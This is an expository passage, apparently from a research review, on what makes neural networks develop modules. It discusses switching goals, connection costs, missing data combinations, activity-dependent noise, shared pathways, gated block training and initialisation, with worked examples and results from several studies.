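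It is hard to define exactly when goals share sub-tasks. The AI Safety Camp team that had the idea of a separate goal module found no formal definition in the papers they read, so they wrote one in 2022. Under their definition, the change between two loss functions, L₁ and L₂, is modular if some network N₁ does well on L₁, some network N₂ does well on L₂, and the two networks have identical parameters except in a single module. For simplicity, the team assumed a network with many spare parameters and took "does well" to mean the lowest possible loss.

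A reader pointed out that spare parameters let almost any change count as modular. Suppose a tenth of a network's parameters is enough either to tell cats from dogs or to count vertical lines. Two networks, one for each task, could then differ only in that tenth, with the other nine tenths idle and identical. They would satisfy the definition even though the tasks have nothing in common. The team accepted the point. A better definition would have to require the unchanged parameters to be useful for both goals.

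The retina task supports the claim that a modular network needs little change. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used this task with units that output values close to 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". Suppose two modules output L and R, and the last unit answers "yes" when L + R + b is at least 0. With b = −1 it computes "L and R", and with b = 0 it computes "L or R". In the paper's simulation, each offspring has a 1/48 chance of a mutation that raises a given unit's threshold b by one step, so about 20 of every 1,000 offspring would switch from "and" to "or".

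However, a tangled network can switch between these goals just as easily. Suppose its last two hidden units output A, the answer to "L and R", and O, the answer to "L or R", each computed from all eight pixels with no separate part for either side. The last unit can then use A + O + b, where b = −1 gives "L and R" and b = 0 gives "L or R", so the same mutation makes the switch. The networks differ only when the goal is new, such as "L and not R". The modular network can reach this goal from "L or R" by changing the sign of one weight, so that it computes L − R. The tangled network cannot reach it by changing its last unit, because A and O are the same whether a single object is on the left or the right.

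Whether a smaller search is faster depends on the training method. Evolution relies on random mutations, so if a switch requires three particular changes of threshold at once, each with a probability of 1/48, only about one offspring in 110,000 has all three. Gradient descent can change thousands of parameters in one step, but it can still slow down in large networks, particularly when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The AI Safety Camp team guessed, without proof, that the time needed close to a solution grows at a rate between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself.

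The last step of the argument also fits evolution better than ordinary training. Networks in a population compete, so those that adapt quickly after a switch leave more copies. Ordinary training has only one network, so nothing directly rewards it for being easy to change. It may still move towards a solution that the goals share, as the linear model does.

### The retina experiment, repeated

The AI Safety Camp team also tried to reproduce the retina result, and mostly failed. Their networks evolved to be non-modular under the fixed goal, as expected, but also under alternating goals. The team tried different mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents, and none of these produced modules.

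The team's replication left out the original's logic circuits and used a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduced. They doubted that the choice of rule should matter if the effect is as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested. In 2022 they were planning a closer replication, and reported that Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it.

The team's explanation was that repeatedly switching between the same two goals rewards networks for being good at that particular switch, as in the example with A and O. Modular networks may perform better on new goals, but alternating between two goals doesn't test this. The team also considered a simpler explanation, that their search could not find the modular solutions.

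Two other results suggest that repeated switching does not generally produce networks tuned to one switch. *Facilitated Variation* (2008) found that simulated organisms that evolved under modularly varying goals were better prepared for new goals than organisms from constant environments, provided that the new goals belonged to the same family as the old ones. Some of their mutations had a large effect on one module and little effect on the others. A network tuned to a single switch would probably lack this advantage.

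The other result comes from Clune and colleagues, who alternated goals on the same retina task. They used much the same mutations as Kashtan and Alon but a different algorithm for choosing parents. Alternating goals did raise modularity, but the size of the effect depended on how often the goal changed, and it was weak when the changes were too slow. A separate group has therefore reproduced the retina result at least once, but the failed attempt suggests that the result depends on details of the simulation that nobody has identified.

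### Goals that never repeat

To prevent networks from becoming tuned to one switch, the team proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-tasks, without ever repeating one. They called this "randomly sampled modularly varying goals". In the two-digit task, a network would have to output a times the left digit plus b times the right, and a and b would change every so often. The network would not receive a and b as inputs, so it would have to discover each change from its errors.

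A reader of the proposal tried a version of this with gradient descent, using a network whose second-to-last layer had only two units. In the runs with a fixed goal, the network was trained on the sum of the digits for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). In the other runs, a and b were random nonzero integers between −8 and 8 that changed every 10 epochs. Both were 1 for the last 10 epochs, so all the networks finished on the same task.

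To measure modularity, the experimenter kept one digit fixed, replaced the other with a random one, and compared the network's activity before and after. If v and w are the two lists of activations, the score is

|v − w| / √(|v| |w|),

where the bars stand for the length of a list, treated as a vector. In a modular network, the part that reads the fixed digit should stay the same, which keeps the score low. The average was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varied goals, over about four runs each. That is a fall of roughly a fifth, and larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02 for the fixed goal and 0.05 for the varied ones. Once or twice, a network with varied goals failed to learn anything.

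The experimenter was not satisfied with the score. Its serious weakness is that it depends only on lengths and distances, which do not change when the space of activity is rotated. A layer with one unit for digit a and another for digit b gets the same score as a layer whose units carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A lower score therefore doesn't show that separate units came to handle the two digits. The score could also fall because a part of the activity that is the same for every picture grew larger.

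Training could plausibly produce the mixed solution here, because varied goals favour any network that keeps both digits recoverable, as the units u and v did in the earlier example. Ablating directions in the joint activity, as Saha and colleagues did, would show whether the network keeps the digits apart. Ablating single units would show whether it also separates them by neuron.

### A cost on connections

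Modules can also evolve when the goal never changes, but good performance alone seldom produces them. Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), evolved the connections of networks with 96 inputs and 48 hidden units. Earlier work had found that, at this size, a network with modular wiring fixed in advance outperformed networks without it on the task. Yet the evolved networks were no more modular than random rewirings of themselves. Small mutations left them stuck at local maxima, unable to reach the better modular designs. Copying whole sub-networks, instead of changing one connection at a time, seemed to make those designs reachable.

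Clune and colleagues added a connection cost, a penalty on the number, strength or length of a network's connections. In their main experiment, the penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs and output had fixed positions, and the other units were placed to minimize this sum. The researchers evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on "L and R" alone, with 50 runs per condition. Selection always used performance, but used the penalty only a quarter of the time.

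| Measure (Clune and colleagues) | With connection cost | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 56% | 0% |
| Runs with one unit that detects each object perfectly | 39% | 0% |
| Median accuracy | 100% | 98% |
| Median generations to adapt from "L and R" to "L or R" | 3 | 65 |
| Median generations to adapt from "L or R" to "L and R" | 12 | 222.5 |

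The difference in Q is weak evidence on its own, because the networks with a connection cost had fewer connections, and sparse networks tend to get a higher Q whatever they do. Clune and colleagues also found a higher Q on a task with no left and right sub-tasks, which was to report whether any four pixels were on. The functional results are stronger evidence, because they show that in many runs the two halves of the network did different jobs.

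In control experiments, penalizing the number of connections, regardless of their length, also produced modules. Penalizing length still produced modules when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, which rules out the explanation that modules formed only because each object's pixels were next to each other. Replacing the penalty with a random number did not help, and neither did making mutations ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them. The result also held for two other tasks built from XORs, and another research group found the same effect in the design of computer chips.

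Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance throughout the range, which explains why selecting for performance alone did not favor modular ones. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, lower cost went with higher modularity, so selecting for lower cost as well moved the population towards modules.

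To test adaptation, the researchers took 50 perfect networks from each condition and changed the goal once. No network had been exposed to the new goal before, so none could have been tuned to the switch, a possibility that alternating between two goals cannot rule out. The networks with a connection cost adapted about 20 times as fast. But they were also smaller, and the cost still applied after the switch, so some of the advantage may come from having fewer connections to adjust. A comparison with equally sparse but non-modular networks would separate the effect of modularity from that of having fewer connections.

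A connection cost under a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as alternating goals did at their best, and combining the two produced more than either alone. With a connection cost, the trainer also doesn't need to know the sub-tasks in advance. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) describes another way modularity can arise without changing goals. A network of genes has to produce new patterns of activity while preserving old ones, and modules keep the patterns from interfering with each other.

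### From evolution to gradient descent

Most of this evidence comes from evolved networks with a few dozen units at most. *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) applied switching goals to an image classifier. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network learns a new skill by overwriting the weights that supported an old one. In one experiment, a network alternated between learning to recognise birds and learning to recognise dogs, while a comparison network learned only birds. The researchers then trained both networks on cats and ships and measured how much the weights within and between modules changed.

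*Designing Neural Network for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting Inspired by Brain Modularity*, a project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, reports that repeatedly switching goals produced a highly modular network that forgot less. The researchers also switched goals for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. These results support the method beyond simulated evolution, but the bird and dog tasks are not two combinations of known sub-tasks. The modular network could therefore have divided up the work in almost any way, whereas the retina task lets researchers check whether each module detects one object.

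Connection costs have had mixed results when carried over to gradient descent. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) used them to obtain separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement in reinforcement-learning agents. But a penalty on the absolute size of the weights had the opposite effect in Filan and colleagues' fully connected classifiers. That penalty ignores where a weight lies, so it can make a network sparse without favouring links inside a group. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) bases its penalty on Poisson noise, the random variation in counts of events such as nerve impulses, and reports both modular wiring and better generalisation to new combinations. Like Clune and colleagues' connection cost, this penalty encourages modules without any switching of goals.

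## Which combinations of examples favour separate modules

Even with a single goal and a fixed training set, a trainer can choose which examples the set contains. Most tasks have several underlying variables, such as the two digits in a picture, and a training set may include every combination of their values or only some. Which combinations are missing can determine whether separate modules are the better solution, but only if training also includes a penalty that separate modules reduce.

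### The corners of the data

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly which data favour separate neurons in a simple model. A linear network receives several variables, s₁, s₂ and so on, and encodes them in the activity z of a larger number of neurons. It must be able to recover the variables perfectly from that activity:

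z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0.

Activity cannot be negative, as with the firing rate of a biological neuron or the output of a ReLU, a common artificial unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs 0 otherwise. Among all networks that meet these conditions, the researchers looked for the one with the lowest energy,

average of |z|² + λ( |W_in|² + |W_out|² ),

where |W|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets their importance. They call a network modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable, which is a strict form of specialisation.

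Whether the most efficient network is modular depends on the biases, which have to keep activity from falling below zero. Suppose s₁ and s₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the training set contains all nine combinations once, so that the data fill a square. The sum s₁ + s₂ can be as low as −2, so a neuron that carries it needs a bias of 2. Its activity is then s₁ + s₂ + 2, which has a mean square of 5.33. Two neurons that each carry one variable, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, encode the variables just as strongly, but their mean squares add up to only 3.33, so separate neurons are more efficient.

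Removing the corner where both variables are −1 raises the lowest sum to −1, so the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1, and its average squared activity falls to 2.5. The pure neurons still have to cover the whole range from −1 to 1. For the remaining eight examples, the pure pair with the lowest total average squared activity is 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂. Its total is 2.75, so the mixed neuron now has the lower activity. One sum can't determine two variables, so the best network needs more than this neuron, but it will contain some mixed neurons.

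Whether separate neurons are better depends on the position of the missing example. If the trainer removes the central example, where both variables are 0, separate neurons are still better, because the pure pair has a penalty of 3.5 and the mixed neuron 5.5.

For the general condition, let s̄ be the variables after subtracting their means, with signs chosen so that each variable's lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best network is modular if and only if every weighted mixture w of two or more variables satisfies

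(min w·s̄)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)².

The first sum runs over all pairs of different variables, and the angle brackets mean an average over the examples. The left side is the penalty for the mixed neuron's bias, adjusted for correlations, and the right side is the penalty for the pure neurons' biases. For a neuron that weights both variables equally, the full square gives 4 on the left and 2 on the right. Removing the corner changes these values to 1.28 and 1.53, so the condition fails. The constant λ does not appear because separating the variables never increases the penalty for the weights.

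The condition also has a geometric form. The ranges and correlations of the variables define an ellipse, and the best network is modular if the smallest convex shape around the examples encloses that ellipse. For the full square, the ellipse is a circle that just fits inside. Removing the corner leaves a diagonal edge that cuts through the ellipse, so the condition is not met.

Correlation alone does not violate the condition. If all nine combinations remain but the two variables usually agree, the difference s₁ − s₂ is usually small. This lowers the penalty on a neuron that carries the difference, but the neuron still needs a bias of 2 for the rare extreme cases. If each variable has a mean of zero and c is the average of s₁s₂, the condition for this neuron is 4 − 2c > 2. This holds for any c below 1, and c can reach 1 only if the two corners where the variables disagree are missing from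 the data.

This seems to conflict with Béna and Goodman's result that two halves of a network did not specialise when their digits depended strongly on each other. Rare examples may explain part of the difference. In one experiment, Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on only the four corners of a square, one of which made up 1% of the data. The network was modular when errors were penalised heavily, but when the researchers lowered the penalty, it became less accurate on the rare corner and mixed the variables. A strong correlation also makes some combinations rare, although Béna and Goodman's networks differed from these in many other ways too.

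### From the model to trained networks

The researchers also tested these ideas on nonlinear networks. In one task, each input was a nine-by-nine image with one pixel switched on. A network with 25 hidden ReLU units had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel, and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When the network was trained on all 81 combinations, with penalties on weights and activity, each hidden unit encoded either the region or the position.

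Removing one corner combination did not change this, but removing more of the corner produced mixed units. The linear condition also holds without one corner in a grid this large. For an equal mixture, the left side is still about 50 and the right side about 31. For the same amount of statistical dependence, removing or duplicating combinations along the diagonal caused less mixing than removing corners. The team found a similar pattern in a network that compressed three variables and in another trained on realistic images.

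Recurrent networks followed the same rule when they had to produce two cosine waves. If one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, the neurons mixed the waves, because some combinations of extreme values never occur. For example, cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is 1 or −1, so two corners of the square are missing. When the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination, and the networks represented them in separate neurons.

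In another experiment, a network moved through small rooms and had to keep track of its own position and its displacement from a reward. When the reward was in one of two fixed places in every room, individual neurons encoded both. When some rooms had randomly placed rewards, different neurons encoded position and displacement, even though position and reward were still correlated overall.

A trainer may therefore only need to add the missing extreme combinations, rather than balance the whole data set. These combinations must be common enough that the network has to get them right to reach a low loss. For two digits that a network treats as quantities, the extreme combinations are 0 with 0, 0 with 9, 9 with 0 and 9 with 9. If the network treats the digits as ten unrelated categories, every category counts as an extreme value. The theory then guarantees separate neurons if all hundred pairs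 occur, but doesn't establish how many could be missing.

Correlated data can also mislead researchers looking for modules. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron encoded one object. When an analysis included only two of the objects, neurons that encoded the third seemed to encode both of the others, because the third object's position partly predicted theirs.

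The data alone did not produce modules. When the researchers removed the energy penalties and the restriction to positive activity from the pixel task, the units mixed region and position even though all the combinations were present. If activity can be negative, no neuron needs a bias, and the mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 have the same total squared activity as s₁ and s₂, so nothing in the loss favours neurons that each encode only one of the two.

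### Noise that grows with activity

Noise inside a network can act as a penalty that favours separate modules. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete trained fully connected networks, with three hidden layers of 32 units, to compute four unrelated functions. Each function depended on one of four independently varying inputs. The wiring split into four channels when the variance of the noise grew in proportion to a unit's activity, as in Poisson noise, or to the square of that activity, but noise of constant size did not produce modules.

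Noise in a unit reaches the next layer through the unit's outgoing weights. If the variance is proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activity, the extra squared error is proportional to the sum of W²|h|^α over the outgoing connections. For α = 0, this is an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which stays the same when the units' activity is rotated into mixtures. For α = 2, it becomes

L_WA = Σ Wⱼₖ² hₖ²,

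where Wⱼₖ is the weight from unit k to unit j. A unit with an activity of 2 and outgoing weights of 1 and 3 contributes 2² × (1² + 3²) = 40. A silent unit contributes nothing, and neither does an active one with no outgoing weights.

With no noise, adding L_WA to the loss produced four channels. Penalising activity alone also produced modules but left some units permanently inactive, while penalising squared weights alone did not produce modules. Dropout is another kind of noise whose variance grows with the square of activity, and switching off 5% of units at random also produced modular wiring. This may be a second reason why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clustered, besides the near-copies that Lange and colleagues found.

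The channels closely matched the structure of the task. When the researchers mixed two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network combined those two in its first layer and kept four separate channels afterwards. When they mixed two of the outputs instead, the network kept four channels until the last layer.

The method needs a great many examples. The researchers estimate the number required for D independent inputs as

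N* ≈ βD (L/Δx)ᴰ.

L is the range of each input, Δx is the width of a region small enough for the functions to be nearly straight, and β is a factor above 1 that allows for imprecision. A network needs neighbouring examples that differ in the second input to learn that the first output does not depend on it. A small region must contain at least D examples to separate the effects of D inputs, and each added input multiplies the number of regions. With ten regions along each input and β set to 1, the formula gives 10 examples for one input, 200 for two and 40,000 for four. In the experiments, the number of examples at which modules appeared grew exponentially with D. A learner given the matching of inputs to outputs in advance could treat the task as D separate problems and would need about as many examples as for one problem.

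The researchers trained networks without noise, then added it during testing. With enough training examples, networks trained with L_WA made smaller errors than those trained with a penalty on squared weights, and this advantage appeared together with the modular wiring. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs have to cancel, and noise disrupts the cancellation.

The gains in extrapolation came from networks with built-in modules, trained without L_WA. One network, with a separate channel for each of two inputs, learned the bell-shaped function exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)) from examples in which the inputs had the same sign. Its error was about as low on inputs with different signs, where a fully connected network did much worse. In 20 runs, two or three modular networks instead learned a function that fitted the training data but had a ridge elsewhere.

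These training data never combine a large positive input with a large negative one, and missing combinations of this kind led to mixing in Dorrell and colleagues' networks. Built-in modules can therefore make up for missing combinations that emergent modules would probably need.

### Labels that invite memorising

Even when the training set contains every combination, a network can learn the task without using the underlying variables. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied a task with eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. The input gives an object's features and its position, which is unique to that object. Some outputs, such as a left or right turn, depend only on the features. Others are actions unique to one object.

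A network that uses only the features can learn the turns from as few as three of the eight objects. Three objects chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91%. A network that relies on the unique positions must be trained on all eight.

The researchers solved the learning equations exactly for linear networks with a hidden layer, trained from small initial weights. For every data set in the family they studied, a fully connected network used the unique inputs for part of its answer about the turns. This still happened when the two kinds of output had separate hidden layers, as long as both layers received all the inputs. The part responsible for turns specialised only when the researchers also cut it off from the unique inputs, so they had to divide the task correctly before the modules would specialise.

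The researchers then trained convolutional networks on pictures of three handwritten digits. The networks had 30 outputs that identified each digit separately and 1,000 outputs, one for each number from 0 to 999. A network that used the same layers for both sets of outputs did poorly on new pictures. A second network had two parallel sets of layers, each with half as many filters. Its individual-digit outputs had almost no error on new pictures, but its whole-number outputs did not generalise well.

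The whole-number labels favour a solution like the table of a hundred detectors, with one entry per combination. In the linear theory, a hidden layer not connected to such labels learns exactly as if they did not exist. If the task does not require these labels, a trainer could therefore get the same benefit by leaving them out of the training data.

### Shared pathways learn faster

The speed of learning also influences which solution a network finds. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses networks that are linear except for gates that switch pathways on or off for each example. In its main task, the network must pass information from any one of M input channels to any one of M output channels, applying the same transformation each time. The network could build a separate pathway for each of the M² routes or send them all through one shared hidden layer,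 and either solution can fit the data perfectly.

Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden pathway. Apart from a constant, the weights in the middle of that pathway grow at the rate

(P/M²) B₁² (S − B₂B₁²D).

B₁ is the strength of the weights at either end, B₂ is the strength of those in the middle, S measures how strongly input and output are related in the data, and D is the variance of the input. With M = 10, P is 1 for a dedicated pathway and 100 for one that all routes share. When the weights are equal, the middle of the shared pathway therefore learns 100 times as fast as the middle of a dedicated one. Once the shared pathway produces the right outputs, little error remains for the dedicated pathways to learn from.

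The strength of this effect depends on which combinations appear in training. When each input occurred with only a few outputs, sharing had little advantage, and networks failed on routes they had not practised. When each input occurred with about 40% of the outputs, networks reliably learned the shared solution and also handled the unpractised routes. Experiments on images, with 1,600 and 10,000 routes, gave a similar threshold. The initial weights also had to be small, since networks with large ones learned the trained routes just as well but did not transfer to new ones.

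This may help explain why Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice when they had to compute a + b and c + d. Each pair of numbers always went to its own output, so no example required the network to send the first sum to the second output. Training on examples that did might have encouraged the networks to learn a single adder. However, Saxe and colleagues specified the gates in advance, and Csordás and colleagues' networks had to learn the routing as well.

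Faster learning does not necessarily lead to strict modules. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to ordinary ReLU networks, whose units determine their own gating. The network had to list the properties of an object in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, while others applied in only one. The trained network behaved like four overlapping pathways, whereas a strictly modular network would have a separate part for each context. Three of the pathways handled context, and each of these was active in two contexts. These pathways produced some wrong outputs, which the others cancelled.

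This arrangement reduced the loss fastest because it reused the same units in several contexts. Adding contexts or hidden layers increased the overlap. More varied training data can thus encourage reuse while making the parts of a network harder to separate.

### Which tasks have to be seen together

The number of possible combinations grows quickly when each task draws on several modules from a larger set. With ten modules, there are 1,023 ways to choose one or more. In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) asked how a learner could recover the modules without seeing every combination. They generated data from a teacher network with known modules and used it to train a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network for each task.

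Given unlimited data, a hypernetwork can provably identify the modules of a teacher network, up to a linear transformation, without training on an exponential number of module combinations. In experiments with limited data, modular architectures generalised to new combinations, but monolithic ones did not.

The architecture already provided the modules, so training only had to find their contents. Recovery "up to a linear transformation" also allows mixtures, so the adding network with the mixed units u and v would count as having recovered the two digits without separating them.

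The training tasks also have to link the modules. If half the tasks used only modules 1 and 2, and the other half only modules 3 and 4, no example would show how a module from the first pair combines with one from the second. A trainer who can include only some of the combinations should therefore choose tasks that overlap in the modules they use.

Standard networks can sometimes generalise to new combinations without a modular architecture. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that they did so as data and model size increased, as long as the training tasks covered the range of possible tasks well enough. In the networks that succeeded, a linear readout could recover the components of the task from the hidden activity. As with u and v, this does not show that different units handle different components.

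Coverage may not be enough if the network has the wrong depth or density of connections. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent produced solutions built from reusable parts only within a narrow range of both. Outside that range, it produced fractured solutions. They developed a pruning method to recover suitable connections and a way to estimate the right depth, both of which change the network rather than the data.

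### Many tasks in one network

Training one network on many tasks at once is another way to vary the examples without changing the goal over time. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on a set of short cognitive tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In some networks, units formed clusters that specialised in particular tasks, while in others trained on the same tasks, most units took part in many of them.

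Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 of these tasks with softplus units, whose output is always positive, and tanh units, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. They focused on two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. For each unit, they compared how much its activity varied during the two tasks. By this measure, 74% of softplus units specialised in one task, against 30% of tanh units.

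Ablation showed the same contrast. Removing selected units from the softplus network gave a score of 0.59 for disrupting one task while sparing the other. In the tanh network, this worked only when removing directions in the units' joint activity, rather than individual units. Even after a suitable rotation of that activity, the tanh network scored 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the softplus network.

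Driscoll and colleagues (2024) suggested that such networks contain functional structure that does not correspond to single units. They described shared dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity that a network reuses across tasks. A network organised this way could have separate parts for common operations but not for each task, so a researcher who looks only for a cluster per task might miss those parts.

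Saha and colleagues' two networks learned the same tasks, so the data cannot explain why only one had specialised units. The type of unit is a more likely cause. Dorrell and colleagues' theory predicts separate neurons only when activity cannot be negative, and Qian and colleagues found that L_WA produced much clearer modules with ReLU-type units than with tanh units. The partial separation in the tanh network may instead come from the tasks, because the two that Saha and colleagues compared had little to share.

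## Whether the order of training matters

After choosing the training examples, a trainer still has to decide when to show each one to the network. Researchers use "curriculum" to mean putting easy examples before hard ones, finishing training on one task before starting the next, or enlarging the network as tasks arrive. Each could produce modules in a different way.

Easy examples can isolate a sub-task. Suppose a network is trained first on single digits beside a blank space, and later on adding two digits. There are no pairs to memorise in the first stage, so a table with one detector per pair is useless. If the network learns to read each digit regardless of what is beside it, its answers will already be nearly right when pairs appear, and the small remaining error will change the network little. But the network with the mixed units u and v also gives the right answer for single digits,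 if a blank counts as 0, and it works just as well on pairs. This curriculum therefore discourages the table but not the mixed units.

Training in blocks, one task at a time, can separate tasks if one part of the network adapts faster than the rest. When the task changes, the fast part can switch to other weights before the slow part overwrites what it has learned. The most direct way to separate tasks is to grow the network by adding a new part for each one. The trainer can then freeze the old parts so that new learning has to go into the new part.

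### Blocks and shuffled examples

Most networks learn from shuffled data, which interleaves examples of all the tasks, mainly to avoid catastrophic forgetting (also called catastrophic interference). Suppose a network has a single weight w, and the same inputs require w = 1 for task A and w = −1 for task B. If the tasks come in blocks, w moves to 1 and then to −1, so the network forgets A whenever it learns B. If they are interleaved, w settles at 0, which is wrong for both. A larger network can learn both responses if it has an input that identifies the task, and interleaving then protects them because an update that damages either task raises the loss.

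Shuffling also discards the timing of examples, which is the only clue to which ones belong together when nothing in the input identifies the task. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied whether gradient descent could use that timing to divide a network by task.

### Gates that come to stand for tasks

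Their network has several parallel paths, each with a weight matrix Wₚ and a single number cₚ, its gate, which scales the path's output:

y = Σₚ cₚ Wₚ x.

Each task is a fixed matrix that maps inputs to correct outputs. The tasks alternate in blocks, and the network receives no signal that identifies the task or marks a switch. Gradient descent trains both the weights and the gates. Two penalties keep the gates from going negative and hold their overall size near 1.

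With two tasks and two paths, the equations reduce to a simpler form in which each path is a pair of numbers, wₚ, that give its match to each task:

τ_w dwₚ/dt = cₚ (y* − y),

τ_c dcₚ/dt = wₚ · (y* − y) − the slope of the penalties.

Here y* is the right output for the current task, and τ_w and τ_c set how slowly the weights and gates change. In the main simulation τ_w was 1.3 and τ_c was 0.03.

Suppose path 1 matches the first task, (1, 0), path 2 matches the second, (0, 1), and only gate 1 is open. When the second task begins, the error is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The dot product of the error with path 1 is −1 and with path 2 is 1, so gate 1 starts to close and gate 2 starts to open. The weights of path 1 also start to move towards the second task, but about 43 times more slowly. The weights of path 2 don't change at first because gate 2 is still at 0. Suppose instead that both paths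 match the first task and both gates are at ½. The error then changes both gates equally, so they cannot select a path, and both paths have to relearn.

Training began near this second state, with tiny random weights and equal gates. The penalties do not favour specialisation, since two gates of ½ also add up to 1. But a small chance difference between the paths makes the gates unequal, so the paths learn different things, which moves the gates further apart. After several blocks, each path matched one task and the network adapted to each switch mainly by changing its gates. The same network without the penalties and the faster gates kept overwriting its weights.

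For a network that has fully specialised, Sandbrink and colleagues derived how much specialisation survives a switch. If c̄ is the difference between the gates, which goes from 1 to −1, and w̄ is the specialisation of the weights, then

w̄ = √( 1 − ½ (τ_c/τ_w)(1 − c̄²) ).

Halfway through the switch, when c̄ is 0, specialisation has fallen to 0.71 if gates and weights are equally fast, but only to 0.99 with the values from the simulation.

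Long blocks helped even when the total training time stayed the same, even though a longer block also gives the next task more time to reverse what the network has learned. Early in training, the changes from two successive blocks cancel to a first approximation, leaving a net change that grows with the square of the block length. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the gain from each pair of blocks and halves the number of pairs, so specialisation grows twice as fast. The derivation holds only for blocks much shorter than the time the gates need to change, but the simulations showed the same trend over a wider range of block lengths.

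Very rapid switching worked in Kashtan and colleagues' linear model because one set of weights satisfied both goals. In this network, no single setting of weights and gates can satisfy every task, because the correct answer for the same input depends on the task.

Gates came to represent tasks only when the blocks were long enough and the gates were penalised and changed faster than the weights. If the tasks have many dimensions, the gates change faster without any adjustment, because each gate adds up the error from every dimension. With four paths and two tasks, several paths shared a task unless a penalty on squared weights shut down the spare ones. Specialisation declined gradually as the tasks became more alike.

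The paths could also represent sub-tasks. In one experiment, each of three tasks was the sum of two out of three hidden components, so any two tasks shared a component. The paths specialised in the components instead of the tasks. In another experiment, a network that had learned three tasks separately later learned their pairwise sums much faster than the network that kept overwriting its weights.

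The paths in these experiments were built-in modules that training then specialised. A further experiment replaced them with an ordinary fully connected linear network with two layers. When the second layer learned faster and had similar penalties, it took over the role of the gates, and units in the first layer divided between the tasks. These modules emerged during training, though the researchers had to treat the two layers differently to get them.

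The evidence from nonlinear networks is weaker. The team attached a gated layer to the last hidden layer of an image classifier that could already recognize handwritten digits, then alternated between the usual labels and a rearranged set in which, for instance, a 3 counts as a 6. After the first few switches, the network recovered its accuracy quickly, while a version without the penalties and fast gates had to relearn each time. But both tasks use the same pictures and differ only in the labels, so the experiment shows the network switching between two final steps, not dividing the work of recognition.

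### The same order from different initial weights

Order may have little effect if the network starts from unsuitable weights. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed a linear network with two hidden units that race to learn the same relationship. Let h be a unit's output weight and w its list of input weights. Gradient descent leaves the imbalance λ = h² − |w|² unchanged throughout training, and the unit's speed of learning depends on

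k = √(4s² + λ²),

where s is the strength of the relationship in the data. With s = 1, k is 2 for a balanced unit and 3.6 for one with λ = 3. A unit with a large enough advantage learns the whole relationship before the other has begun, and the other stays idle.

Specialisation here means that the network uses only a few units for a task and leaves the rest free, not that it divides the task into sub-tasks. This matters when the network learns tasks in sequence, because a free unit can learn the next task.

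The team then trained nonlinear networks with two hidden units on data generated by a network with one. Specialisation depended most on how unequal the two output weights were at the start, both for ReLU units and for sigmoidal ones, whose output levels off at each end. Earlier work had found that sigmoidal networks specialise and ReLU networks do not, but Jarvis and colleagues obtained the opposite with suitable initial weights. The difference that Saha and colleagues found between softplus and tanh networks might therefore also depend on the networks' initial weights.

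Next, the networks learned a second task, with new output weights but the same hidden units. If only one unit had learned the first task, forgetting was usually worst when the tasks were moderately similar, because the network reused that unit and overwrote what it had learned. When the tasks were very different, the network used the idle unit instead. If both units had learned the first task, the network reused both for the second, and forgetting was worst when the tasks were least alike. Large, unequal output weights for the second task could produce this latter pattern even in a network that had specialised.

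Initial weights also determined whether elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting, worked. This method estimates how important each weight is to the first task and penalises changes to the important ones during the second. In specialised networks, a suitable penalty preserved the unit used for the first task and let the idle one learn the second, so the network did well on both. In the others, both units were equally important to the first task, and the penalty either stopped new learning or failed to prevent forgetting. All these networks learned the tasks one after the other, so a blocked order does not by itself determine whether the tasks end up in separate units.

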